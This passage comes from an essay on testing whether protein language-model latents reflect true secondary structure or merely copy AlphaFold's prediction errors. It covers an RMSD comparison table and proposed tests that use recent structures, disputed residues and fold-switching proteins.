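| Q46927 | 4d79 | 0.43 | 17 | 0.703 | 0.699 |
| P0AC98 | 5zug | 0.30 | 16 | 0.725 | 0.694 |
| Q47208 | 3dmy | 0.44 | 50 | 0.492 | 0.500 |
| P0ADR8 | 9hs1 | 1.51 | 28 | 0.488 | 0.516 |
| P0ABE5 | 5oc0 | 0.44 | 39 | 0.987 | 0.960 |
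| Q46901 | 5h9f | 4.96 | 12 | 0.302 | 0.283 |

The two scores differ by at most 0.031, and the crystal structure gives the higher score for two of the seven proteins. Setlur and colleagues conclude that their results are not due to the use of AlphaFold models. The check does show that, at least for these proteins, the classifiers' scores don't depend on small peculiarities of AlphaFold's coordinates.

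Comparing scores from AlphaFold models with scores from crystal structures is a weak test of circularity here, because five of the AlphaFold models are within 0.44 Å of the crystal structure. The descriptors come mostly from Cα positions, so nearly identical coordinates must give nearly identical scores. A latent that reproduced all of AlphaFold's errors would pass the test just as easily, since these models contain hardly any errors.

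Only Q46901 has a large difference, and its result is hard to interpret. The r.m.s.d. of 4.96 Å over the whole protein may come from one domain moving relative to another, which could leave most of the descriptors almost unchanged because they cover only a few dozen neighbouring residues. The protein also has only 12 active residues. Each contributes up to 1/12, or 0.083, to the average precision, so a single residue can have a larger effect than the 0.019 difference between the two scores.

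The sample is narrow in other ways. The seven proteins cover six of the thousands of latents in layer 4, because latent 2231 appears twice. All seven come from *E. coli*, where AlphaFold is unusually confident. Most of the PDB entries are also old enough for AlphaFold to have trained on them, which would help explain the close matches. The clearest exception, the recent entry 9hs1, has the second-largest r.m.s.d.

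### Tests that can detect copied errors

A better version of the check would use structures released after AlphaFold's training cutoff. AlphaFold may reproduce structures it trained on unusually well, which would make the gap between predicted and experimental labels look smaller than it is for a typical protein. The evaluator would score the same latents on the same residues with both sets of labels. If the tested model also trained on structures, the ones used for the check should postdate its cutoff too.

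This requirement is much easier to meet than the one for testing whether a language model has memorised a protein family. An evaluator could test AlphaFold's labels on all 553 recent targets that Thorstenson started from, including those he removed for their similarity to known sequences. He stresses that a split is clean only relative to a particular model, so the set might not suit a newer predictor such as ESMFold2.

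A lower score on experimental labels would not by itself prove circularity, because an accurate latent would also lose points wherever AlphaFold is right and the deposited structure is wrong. The most direct evidence comes from residues where the prediction and the experiment disagree. In the opening example, the two latents differ on only 50 of the 1,000 residues. Scoring those 50 against the true structure gives 100% for the accurate latent and 0% for the one that copies the predictor.

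The evaluator should score residues that are helix only in the prediction separately from those that are helix only in the crystal structure, because a rarely active latent will mostly match whichever source has the label "not helix", regardless of which is right. Suppose there are 40 residues in each group. A latent active on 30 of the first group and 5 of the second follows the predictor's errors. One active on 5 of the first and 30 of the second follows the experiment, and one active on 18 of each gives no evidence either way. Errors tend to come in runs, so 40 residues may amount to only about ten independent cases, and the test needs many proteins.

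Some disagreements will not come from prediction errors. Rademaker and colleagues found that DSSP gives different states to about 3% of residues even between two copies of the same chain. Terwilliger and colleagues show a region of PDB entry 7t26 where the density is unclear and AlphaFold's version could be a real alternative. Keeping only residues where two crystal forms agree and the density map rules out the prediction would leave a smaller but much cleaner set of disagreements. The earlier figures suggest that about a third of side-chain disagreements would pass the density test.

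Proteins with two known folds can also be used to test latents. In the bacterial protein RfaH, one domain is a pair of helices when it packs against the rest of the protein and a beta barrel when it is released. Many residues therefore change from helix to strand with no change in sequence. AlphaFold's standard model is designed to predict one conformation, so it gives these residues only one set of labels. An evaluator with both experimental structures can check whether helix latents, strand latents or both are active on those residues.

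If only the latents that match the fold AlphaFold predicts are active, AlphaFold DB labels would give them a perfect score without showing that the protein has a second fold. One fold may leave a stronger trace in the evolutionary record, so this result wouldn't prove that the language model copied AlphaFold. Kovalevskiy and colleagues report that researchers can often get AlphaFold to produce another conformation by giving it only part of the alignment, or a small alignment with a template of the desired state. Those predictions could extend the test to proteins with only one experimental structure, but the second set of labels would also come from AlphaFold.
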